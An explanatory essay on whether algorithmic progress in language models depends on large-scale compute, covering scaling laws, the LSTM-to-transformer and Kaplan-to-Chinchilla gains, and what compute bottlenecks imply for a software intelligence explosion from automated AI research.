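# Does algorithmic progress in AI depend on large-scale experiments?

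## The argument and the terms it uses

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall, over time, in the computation developers need to bring a model to a given level of performance. It comes from better model designs, training methods and data. Models also improve because companies buy more and faster chips, which gives developers more computation to use. Algorithmic progress and computation have grown together for more than a decade, so it is hard to say how far either would have gone without the other.

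The answer matters for a forecast about automated AI research. Companies already use AI systems to write code and generate training data for the next systems, and some analysts expect AI to take over the whole job of an AI researcher. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if it did while the stock of AI chips stayed constant. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress from software alone. Automated researchers improve the software, the improved software makes them more capable or more numerous, and the cycle repeats.

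Writers at and around Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, object that the biggest past savings in computation mainly benefited developers who already had a lot of it. If so, automated researchers limited to a fixed stock of chips would slow down, however clever or numerous they were.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a very large formula. During training, a computer adjusts the formula's numerical settings, its parameters, until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this adjustment takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use a common approximation:

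C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The frontier models of early 2024 took around 10²⁵ FLOP, about 80,000 times as much.

Researchers test the trained model on text kept out of training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The validation loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. At one in four, the loss would be about 1.39. Loss changes smoothly as models grow, and most of the measurements in this debate rely on it, though it is not the same as usefulness.

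A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The version that Ho and colleagues start from is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. If developers divide each budget well between parameters and data, the loss above the floor E falls roughly as a power of training compute, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes.

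### The compute-equivalent gain

An improvement in method can be measured by how much less compute it needs to reach a given loss. Suppose an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5 and a new method needs 5 × 10²⁰. The compute-equivalent gain is the first number divided by the second, which is 2, so a developer using the old method would need twice as much training compute to match the new one. A developer's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain.

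A single number can describe the compute a new method saves only if the saving is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead use a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The gain is scale-independent if f is constant, which shifts the scaling line sideways, and scale-dependent if f rises with C, which makes the line steeper.

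A small difference in steepness can make a large difference to the saving as compute grows. For example, if the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.04 under an old method and as C^−0.05 under a new one, setting the two losses equal shows that the compute saving, f(C), grows as C^0.2. The saving then grows tenfold with every hundred-thousandfold increase in compute, so a method that saves a factor of 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP would save a factor of 20 at 10²³ FLOP.

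Any such figure also depends on the reference algorithm, the method used for comparison. If a developer adopts the steeper method once and then only trains larger models with it, the gain over the old method rises every year even though nobody has invented anything further. Progress over the same years is zero when measured against the new method. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference can determine whether progress looks exponential or absent.

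### The pace that needs explaining

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. They gathered published and new test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which later models behave as if they had more parameters and data than they did. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of a little under three each year, which later writers usually round to three.

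Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 yields a total gain of about 22,000-fold. (Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure for 2012–2023, the span of the dataset.) Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They observe no gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models in their data, and they warn that recent innovations might help very small models little or not at all. Over the same years, the physical compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold.

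Anson Ho, a joint first author of that study, has since estimated a faster rate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, he guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, which means it halves about every three and a half months. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. His guess covers all of training, whereas the 2024 estimate left out post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning system.

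Such estimates rely on a few models, often with unknown training compute, and on benchmarks that models saturate too quickly to show long trends. They also rely on statistical assumptions, such as that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Ho reports an objection by the economist Parker Whitfill that true growth could be up to nine times slower than Ho's earlier model implied.

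Even a mid-range estimate is hard to explain. Ho compares GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later. A tenfold gain each year would compound to a factor of about a million between them, yet the two designs are not that different. He gives weight to two plausible explanations, that much of the saving came from better training data and that a handful of scale-dependent innovations became more valuable as training runs grew. If the second is right, the measured pace should vary with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in its summary of the work of Gundlach's group, giving rates for the initial stage of training of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

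### Three uses of compute

The word "compute" covers three activities that the debate often runs together, and a shortage can arise in each of them separately.

The most visible use of research and development compute is the final training run, which produces the system a company releases. Most published figures for training compute refer to this run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, their estimates are 22.6% and 12.3%.

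Most of the remainder is loosely called experiment compute. It includes trial runs at various sizes, though Denain and Wu also count generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Their figures are in dollars, and the experimental share of actual operations is probably lower than the share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho links the size of this spending to the need to test whether new algorithms scale.

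The newest use of compute is running automated researchers, which are AI systems that write code or plan trials. Cunningham and colleagues find no public data on what laboratories spend on this, but they cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running AI models that write code for its own staff) had grown a hundredfold in six months. They still assume that the share is small compared with salaries and experiments.

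If hardware is fixed, all three activities draw on the same chips. If a company doubles its number of automated researchers, it has fewer chips left for the experiments they propose. Better software eases this conflict because it can reduce the compute needed to run both the experiments and the researchers, and Forethought puts considerable weight on this. How much it helps depends on whether useful experiments can shrink as algorithms improve or must stay near the size of the largest models.

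### The argument in three premises

Put together from its various authors, the case for a compute limit runs as follows.

1. Most past gains in efficiency came from innovations whose benefit grows with training compute.
2. Researchers can find such innovations, or confirm that they work, only with large experiments.
3. More research labour cannot replace those experiments.

Therefore, with fixed hardware, automated researchers could not run all the experiments they need, and progress would slow to the pace the hardware can support.

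The premise about past gains concerns training compute, while the other two concern experiment compute. If gains grow with training compute, then the amount of training compute limits what new algorithms can deliver, however easy they are to discover. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A now stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. While A is below T, capability rises in proportion to A. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until training compute increases, even if algorithms keep improving.

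Alternatively, they suggest, developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for any other kind. A research effort with a fixed budget might look for and find different algorithms, in which case past gains would be a poor guide to what it could achieve.

A company that can train at today's frontier keeps that ability when its stock of chips stops growing, so a new idea that helps only in very large runs may still help that company. But older ideas would no longer automatically become more valuable, as they historically did with each larger training run. The worry about testing is more direct, because a fixed stock of chips limits how many large trials a company can run each month, however good its untested ideas are.

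Someone can also accept that past gains were scale-dependent but reject the premise about testing, because a steeper scaling line may be visible in a series of small runs, which researchers then extend to larger sizes. Or someone can grant that large trials are needed today but think labour might replace some of them, because better theory and judgement could leave fewer trials worth running. Economists call the measure of how easily one input can replace another the elasticity of substitution.

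### Who holds what

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, makes the first two claims most plainly in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter. He writes that the largest historical advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", and infers that a software intelligence explosion is harder to achieve than it might seem. He credits compute-dependent advances, chiefly the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and its derivatives, with "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain, a rough judgement for which he shows no calculation.

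Josephson's position on testing is more moderate than the headline claim. Replying to Davidson, who holds that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, he accepts that "mid-scale" experiments on dozens or hundreds of high-end chips probably give enough signal to pick out promising ideas, without constant runs at frontier size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the preprint behind his post, goes further. It accepts that compute-dependent innovations "may often be first identified during smaller-scale experiments", and calls them compute-dependent because of the scale at which their full benefits appear. On this view, researchers still need large runs to confirm ideas, but can find them without such runs.

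Josephson calls an advance compute-dependent if it brings little benefit, or even harm, at small scale. If an advance already helps a small model and helps a large one more, he counts it as compute-independent, but it is scale-dependent by Gundlach and colleagues' definition because its gain grows. An innovation whose benefit is invisible in small runs needs large ones to reveal it, but one with a modest early gain that grows quickly with scale may not. Gundlach and colleagues compare the transformer with its predecessor and provide evidence that gains grow with compute. That evidence does not by itself show that small laboratories could not have made the discoveries.

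Ho starts from existing models of an explosion, which estimate how much software efficiency improves when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, the feedback loop accelerates. He thinks the usual inputs to this calculation contain two errors with opposite effects. Many analyses assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, and replacing that figure with his guess of tenfold makes an explosion look more likely. But the same analyses attribute some progress to research effort when it may have come from larger training runs, and correcting that makes an explosion look less likely.

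Ho leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks are strong, though not strong enough to rule out an explosion. He can imagine automated researchers getting round them with innovations that scale unusually well, or with a great many that don't depend on scale, but he suspects that both are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. He thinks the bottleneck may apply less to better data, and that better training environments alone could perhaps drive an explosion, but he does not know how far that could go and notes that gains from data might depend on scale too. He would still give something like a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. His essay and Josephson's post both appeared in a newsletter where contributors express their own views rather than institutional positions of Epoch AI.

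Fewer people outright defend the claim that labour cannot replace experiments. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson quotes an Epoch blog post as saying that acceleration could last only "until we become bottlenecked on compute", but the quoted sentence is conditional on labour and compute being complements, and the post's authors add that they know of no good estimate of how strongly they are. Eth and Davidson grant that limits on the number of parallel experiments and months-long training runs would slow progress, but argue that plausible workarounds exist. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and their two models gave divergent results.

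## Gains that grow with compute: from LSTMs to transformers

The premise about past gains rests mostly on one change, the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. Until 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, mainly the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, which soon replaced them.

### How the two designs read text

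An LSTM reads a text one token at a time. Its memory is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each token it computes "gates", values between zero and one that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new token to write in, and how much of the result to use for the next prediction. Whatever the network retains about earlier text has to fit in that memory. The memory after the hundredth token depends on the memory after the ninety-ninth, so a computer cannot compute both at once.

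A transformer uses self-attention instead of this kind of running memory. It compares each token with all the earlier ones and computes how much weight to give each. During training the computer already has the whole text, so it can make these comparisons for every position at once. Sanderson and colleagues write that the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text in a recurrent network but stays constant in a transformer. However, the number of comparisons a transformer makes grows with the square of the length.

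AI chips perform thousands of multiplications in parallel and sit partly idle when each step has to wait for the one before. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time, so it takes longer to train than a transformer on the same hardware. The compute-equivalent gains below measure how much a model learns per operation, not per hour, so any time the transformer saves is an additional benefit. A plausible reason the transformer learns more per operation is that it can access earlier tokens directly, while an LSTM has to compress them into a fixed-size memory.

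### From a steeper line to a growing gain

Call the part of the loss above the floor the reducible loss. Suppose it falls as aC^(−α) under the old method and as bC^(−β) under the new one, where C is training compute. A developer who spends C on the old method reaches a reducible loss of aC^(−α). The new method reaches the same loss with some other amount of compute, C′, for which

bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

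Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β). The gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β exceeds α, the gain grows with C, and the constant in front sets the level from which it grows. When that constant is small enough, the new method is worse than the old one in small runs and overtakes it only at larger scale. This is what Josephson means by a compute-dependent advance.

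The formula starts from the old method's budget. One can also start from the new method's budget, C, and calculate how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one's performance. The same algebra gives (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1). The two versions agree for any given pair of models, but they grow at different rates, so they differ greatly over a long extrapolation.

### The MIT experiments

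Gundlach and colleagues, a group based mainly at MIT, trained LSTMs and transformers side by side to measure these exponents. Their transformers had between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and their LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million, tiny by current standards. They trained every model on the same collection of web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

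A fair comparison requires tuning each design well. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, so the group tuned it separately for each design. They tried eight values at each of eleven model sizes in short trial runs, then fitted a curve to the best values to predict the best learning rate for the full runs. For the LSTM, they started from a strong 2017 recipe and changed the parts that suited their data badly. The recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorising a small dataset. With plentiful web text, dropout only did harm, and removing it lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

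Their LSTM also had a single layer, while their transformers grew deeper as they grew wider. The two-layer LSTMs they tested did worse at every size and improved more slowly.

They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss to get the reducible loss, then fitted a power law to the best value that each design reached at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At a reducible loss of 3.4, which the transformer reaches with about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on the published fits, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At 2.5, which the transformer reaches with about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. Extending the fits to the compute of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times.

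The first two figures come from the fitted lines. Using individual training runs instead, the gain at the higher loss is 5.9. At the lower loss, the LSTM's line extends beyond its data. It implies that an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss, while the largest LSTM in the experiment used only about 10¹⁷ by the usual 6ND approximation. The growth of the gain between the two points is therefore partly extrapolated, though only over a short range.

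The group's transformer exponent falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that an independent study found with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. They could not check their LSTM results this way because they found very little literature on how LSTMs scale. They concede that unusually good settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope, and note that researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well. Better settings also closed most of the gap between two optimisers, the simple SGD and the more elaborate Adam, after researchers had long thought that transformers trained much worse with SGD.

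Two details of the set-up suggest that an LSTM might have performed better if configured differently. First, during training, the LSTM's error signal reached back 32 tokens at a time, whereas the transformers worked on sequences of 128. Second, few of the one-layer LSTM's parameters are in the recurrent part that processes the text. With 50,257 possible tokens, the table that converts tokens to numbers takes up about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent part has only about 1.2 million. The two-layer test partly addresses the second concern, but it does not rule out that an LSTM enlarged in some other way would have scaled better.

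### An eightfold gain in a very small run

The measurements support the idea that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they fit less well with the idea that it had little value at small scale.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that the overhead of self-attention makes the transformer impractical at low compute, and that its advantages emerge only in larger models. They cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that LSTMs are more efficient at small scale. But that finding concerned speech models. In the MIT comparison on text, the transformer already needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a run that one V100 can finish in minutes. On the fitted lines, the two designs are equally efficient near 10¹³ FLOP, which is too little compute for either to be useful as a language model.

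Only a small part of this gain comes from later improvements to the transformer. The modern transformer in the comparison has several components that nobody had combined in 2017, so Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four of them reverted to older choices. The newer components together improve efficiency by a factor of 1.33, which leaves the older design with a roughly sixfold gain over the LSTM.

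A researcher in 2017 might still have missed this effect. Most language models at the time were trained on small, fixed datasets, where the main problem was memorisation rather than a shortage of compute, and an LSTM with the right dropout handled that well. The MIT runs had as much text as they could use, so they show that a researcher with a small compute budget but plenty of data would have seen a large effect.

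On text, then, the transformer looks scale-dependent in Gundlach and colleagues' sense but not compute-dependent in Josephson's. Larger runs made an existing advantage bigger and harder to overlook. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) extends this point with a thought experiment in which nobody had discovered the transformer. Someone who built a very poor one in 2026 would still beat an LSTM easily, because a bad implementation might be 100 times better instead of 1,000 times.

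### Extending the lines to 2023

The gains at small scale are far too small to explain the historical estimate of 22,000-fold. Getting close to that estimate requires extending the trend lines to the size of frontier models.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly where the MIT reconstruction places the 2023 frontier, the gain is about 4,400. Between the two measured points, the transformer's compute rises by a factor of about 27 and the gain by a factor of 3.7, so the gain grows as about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. This matches the fitted exponents, since 0.093/0.067 − 1 is also about 0.39. From 3.4 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, compute rises by a factor of about 380,000, which multiplies the starting gain of 29 by 380,000^0.39, or about 150.

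The result depends heavily on the LSTM's exponent. The table below varies only that exponent, holding the gain at 29 and the transformer's exponent at 0.093.

| LSTM exponent | Gain grows as | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | C^0.45 | 9,400 |
| 0.067 (fitted) | C^0.39 | 4,400 |
| 0.070 | C^0.33 | 2,000 |
| 0.075 | C^0.24 | 630 |

The statistical uncertainty on the fitted exponent is only 0.001, but that reflects how well a line fits these particular runs and doesn't account for the chance that a better-tuned LSTM would follow a different line. Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the assumed floor and the choice of data to matter more than fitting error.

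The gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The gain of 4,400 is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the LSTM is the one trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the same fits imply that a transformer could match it with about 400 times less compute. The first comparison suits the history better, because the frontier models of 2023 were transformers.

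The group's reconstruction is more cautious than this extrapolation. It starts from the retro transformer, whose exponent is 0.089, and treats the newer components as a constant gain. The 0.004 difference in exponent lowers the extrapolated gain over the LSTM to about 1,400. The group then separates out the benefit of the better scaling recipe of 2022. This leaves a gain of 352 from the LSTM to what the group calls the Kaplan transformer, an early transformer whose developers follow the scaling advice of 2020. The improved recipe, mixtures of experts (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token) and the smaller component changes account for the remaining factor of about 9.5, for a total of 3,360.

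Because the gains multiply, the natural way to divide up the total is by logarithms. On that measure, the switch to the Kaplan transformer accounts for 72% of the total. Adding the improved recipe, the other scale-dependent change, brings the share to 88%.

A total of 3,360 is still less than a sixth of 22,000. The 2025 version of the paper came closer, with a total of 6,930 by 2023, 89% of it scale-dependent. Its longer reconstruction, to 2025, reached 21,400, with 91% scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, still gives 6,930. Between the two versions, the gains at small scale rose slightly, from 6.3 to 7.9 and from 26 to 29, while the total for 2023 fell by about half. The scale-dependent share barely changed, which makes it a more robust result than the total.

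Gundlach and colleagues also tested the reconstruction by changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction. When they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is fairer because the second version also alters the small-scale losses, which the group had measured, but even the first spans a factor of 74. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. Varying the assumed floor between 1.6 and 2.2 had much less effect.

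Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, gives the results considerable weight but calls the extrapolation heroic. He notes that the slope might change with scale, in which case extrapolating over five more orders of magnitude would give an answer that is far off. He also does not want to rely too much on one paper, and would like to see larger experiments that include better data and post-training, neither of which the MIT group tested. Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that the usual model, in which better algorithms multiply compute by the same factor at every scale, is wrong. This is compatible with Ho's doubts, which are about the size of the effect rather than its direction. The small runs are enough to establish the direction if they are sound, but estimating the size requires assuming that the lines stay straight far beyond those runs.

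### Other estimates of the transformer's gain

Earlier estimates of how much compute the transformer saved range from 20-fold to 60-fold. Sanderson and colleagues based theirs on the paper that introduced the transformer, which compared it with other translation systems. The best earlier system they considered took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, while the smaller of two transformers performed at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a saving of more than 20-fold. The larger transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly matched a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹, a saving of about 50-fold.

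This second comparison is weak evidence about LSTMs because the competing model was ConvS2S, a convolutional network, which processes text through sliding windows and is easy to run in parallel too. The ConvS2S entry was an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions are combined, which takes several times as much compute to train as a single model. Translation also differs from open-ended text prediction.

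Gundlach's group attributes the figure of 60 to Ho and colleagues and contrasts it with their own much smaller gains at small scale. The 60 is a single number for models of many sizes and does not come from matched experiments.

If the gain depends on scale, each estimate holds only near one level of compute, so the estimates need not conflict. In the MIT fits for a modern transformer, the gain passes 20 at around 10¹⁶ FLOP and 60 at around 2 × 10¹⁷, so a sample with larger models would give a higher average. Scale dependence would also prevent the earlier figures from confirming the reconstruction for 2023, because they all concern much smaller compute budgets.

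### Whether architecture changes the slope

Some older evidence suggests that better architectures hardly change how fast models improve with more data. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., Baidu, 2017) measured the scaling exponent, the rate at which error falls as training data grows, in several areas of machine learning. Better architectures lowered the error but did not increase the exponent. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal et al., 2022) found much the same in machine translation. Even replacing a transformer's decoder, the half that writes the translation, with an LSTM barely changed the exponent.

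These results weaken the case that transformers have a steeper line than LSTMs, but do not contradict it outright. The language models that Hestness and colleagues compared were all recurrent, so their comparison did not include the switch to transformers. Bansal and colleagues tested only part of the switch, because they kept self-attention in the half of the model that reads the source sentence. Both groups also measured exponents for data, while the MIT exponents are for compute. As compute grows, developers enlarge the model as well as the dataset. A design that makes better use of extra parameters would therefore have a steeper line in compute even if it gained no more from extra data than its rival. The MIT runs increased both together, in a fixed ratio, so their results do not separate the two effects.

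The historical record does not settle the matter either. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their statistical model and chose one in which the exponents are the same for every architecture. Three others, which let the exponents differ or change over time, predicted held-out results almost as well, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation compared with about 91% for the chosen version. Frontier training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year over the period, so the passage of time is hard to distinguish from the growth of compute in the data. Controlled experiments are the only good way to separate them.

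No larger repeat of the MIT comparison appears to exist. The closest study, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose memory updates can run in parallel during training. It covered 672 training runs on models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, with budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The largest run used several hundred thousand times as much compute as the largest MIT run. At every budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer.

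They attribute this to xLSTM needing less compute to pass information between tokens. For models with the best balance of size and data, loss depended on the number of parameters in almost the same way for both designs. But xLSTM uses less compute per token, so the same total compute can train a larger model. The advantage depends partly on text length, since the transformer's compute grows with the square of the length and xLSTM's only in proportion to it. The main runs favoured xLSTM because they used sequences of 8,192 tokens, 64 times as long as those in the MIT experiments.

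Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, so an outside replication would be welcome. If the result holds, a recurrent network rebuilt for modern hardware can keep up with transformers across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute, which suggests that reading text in order was not what held plain LSTMs back at scale. The MIT finding would still stand, because it concerns the plain LSTM that was available before the transformer. But the large gain in the MIT reconstruction may reflect how little anyone had adapted LSTMs to large amounts of compute, as well as what is special about transformers.

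### The same models, two rates of progress

If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, any yearly rate of progress depends on the choice of reference algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example in which developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then only train larger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, efficiency measured against the LSTM appears to improve by almost 40% a year.

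Gundlach and colleagues use their own fits to quantify this for a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows at the pace of the real frontier. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. The group treats the benefit of mixtures of experts as constant, so every model in the series has the same twofold advantage over dense transformers, which use all of their parameters for every token, and the yearly improvement relative to them is 0%.

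The 63% comes from the growth of compute. If compute rises by a factor of 4.2 a year and the gain over LSTMs grows as C^0.34, the gain rises by a factor of 4.2^0.34, or 1.63, each year. If compute stopped growing, the gain would stop growing too.

Forethought uses the figures in the 2025 version to estimate how much of the measured progress depended on growing compute. With compute rising, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same innovations would have improved efficiency 155-fold, doubling it about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold improvement comes from the switch to the transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

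A rate of algorithmic progress measured at fixed compute is specific to that level of compute. Forethought points out that algorithms that are useless at 10¹⁸ FLOP may become useful at much larger budgets, and that nobody knows how many such algorithms there are. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing today would still have far more compute than any of the MIT experiments used, so the slow progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence about what the company could find.

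## Better scaling recipes: from Kaplan to Chinchilla

A developer who has settled on a transformer still has to decide how large to make it. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Performance suffers if the model has too little training text to make good use of its parameters, or too few parameters to learn enough from the text. A scaling recipe is a rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. The 2022 change from the Kaplan recipe to the Chinchilla recipe is the other scale-dependent gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

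### Two answers to one question

The best division follows from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves the model size N as the only unknown, and setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, moving a little compute from parameters to data gains exactly as much as it loses. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to one, and if α and β are equal, both are one half.

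The first influential answer came from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which estimated that the best model size grows with compute (C) as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The estimate came from models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding tables that convert tokens to numbers. Over the next two years, developers built much larger models, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

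DeepMind then revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. The most direct of three analyses fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and compared models of many sizes at each. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. This best size grew as compute to the power of 0.49, and the other two analyses gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Model size and training data should therefore grow about equally as compute increases, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter.

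To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same budget as Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, for which their methods predicted a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. The budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets in the valley experiment, so the prediction held well outside the range of those runs.

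The comparison was imperfect because the team also changed the optimiser, the tokenizer and the mix of training text, and had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, the predicted model performed much better. It also takes about a quarter as much compute per token to run, a saving that the compute-equivalent gain does not include.

### What the wrong division costs

Calculating the penalty for following the older rule requires values for the constants in the scaling law, and the ones that Hoffmann's team published were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the law again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The fitting program had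 stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. The new fit is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

After correcting Chinchilla's formula, the replication found that optimal model size grows as compute to the power of 0.51 and that the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which confirms Chinchilla's recipe.

The table below compares the two rules using the new fit. Model sizes under the Kaplan rule come from N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, Gundlach and colleagues' conversion of the 2020 result. The penalty is the compute-equivalent gain from switching to the best division.

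| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan rule: parameters, tokens | Best division: parameters, tokens | Loss, Kaplan rule | Loss, best division | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 0.85 billion, 20 billion | 2.566 | 2.553 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion, 22 billion | 2.8 billion, 60 billion | 2.338 | 2.306 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion, 43 billion | 10 billion, 210 billion | 2.177 | 2.126 | 2.3 |
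| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 96 billion, 1.7 trillion | 2.022 | 1.960 | 7.7 |

At 10²⁰ FLOP, the Kaplan rule makes the model 1.7 times too large. The extra parameters lower the loss by 0.062, but training on less text raises it by 0.075, for a net increase of 0.013. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so researchers comparing a single pair of runs at this scale could easily have missed the mistake.

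At 10²⁴ FLOP, the model is 12 times too large and gets about one token for every nine parameters. The extra parameters lower the loss by 0.043, but the shortage of training text raises it by 0.105. The net increase of 0.062 is about five times as large as at 10²⁰ FLOP. Because the loss falls so slowly at this scale, making up the difference takes nearly eight times the compute.

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules both recommend a model of around 250 million parameters near 10¹⁹ FLOP, and their recommendations diverge from there. Under the Kaplan rule, the shortage of data eventually accounts for most of the reducible loss. That part of the loss falls only as C^−0.10, compared with C^−0.18 under the best split of compute between parameters and data. The transformer and LSTM losses followed straight lines with different slopes, whereas the loss under the Kaplan rule follows a curve that touches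 the line for the best split and then bends away from it.

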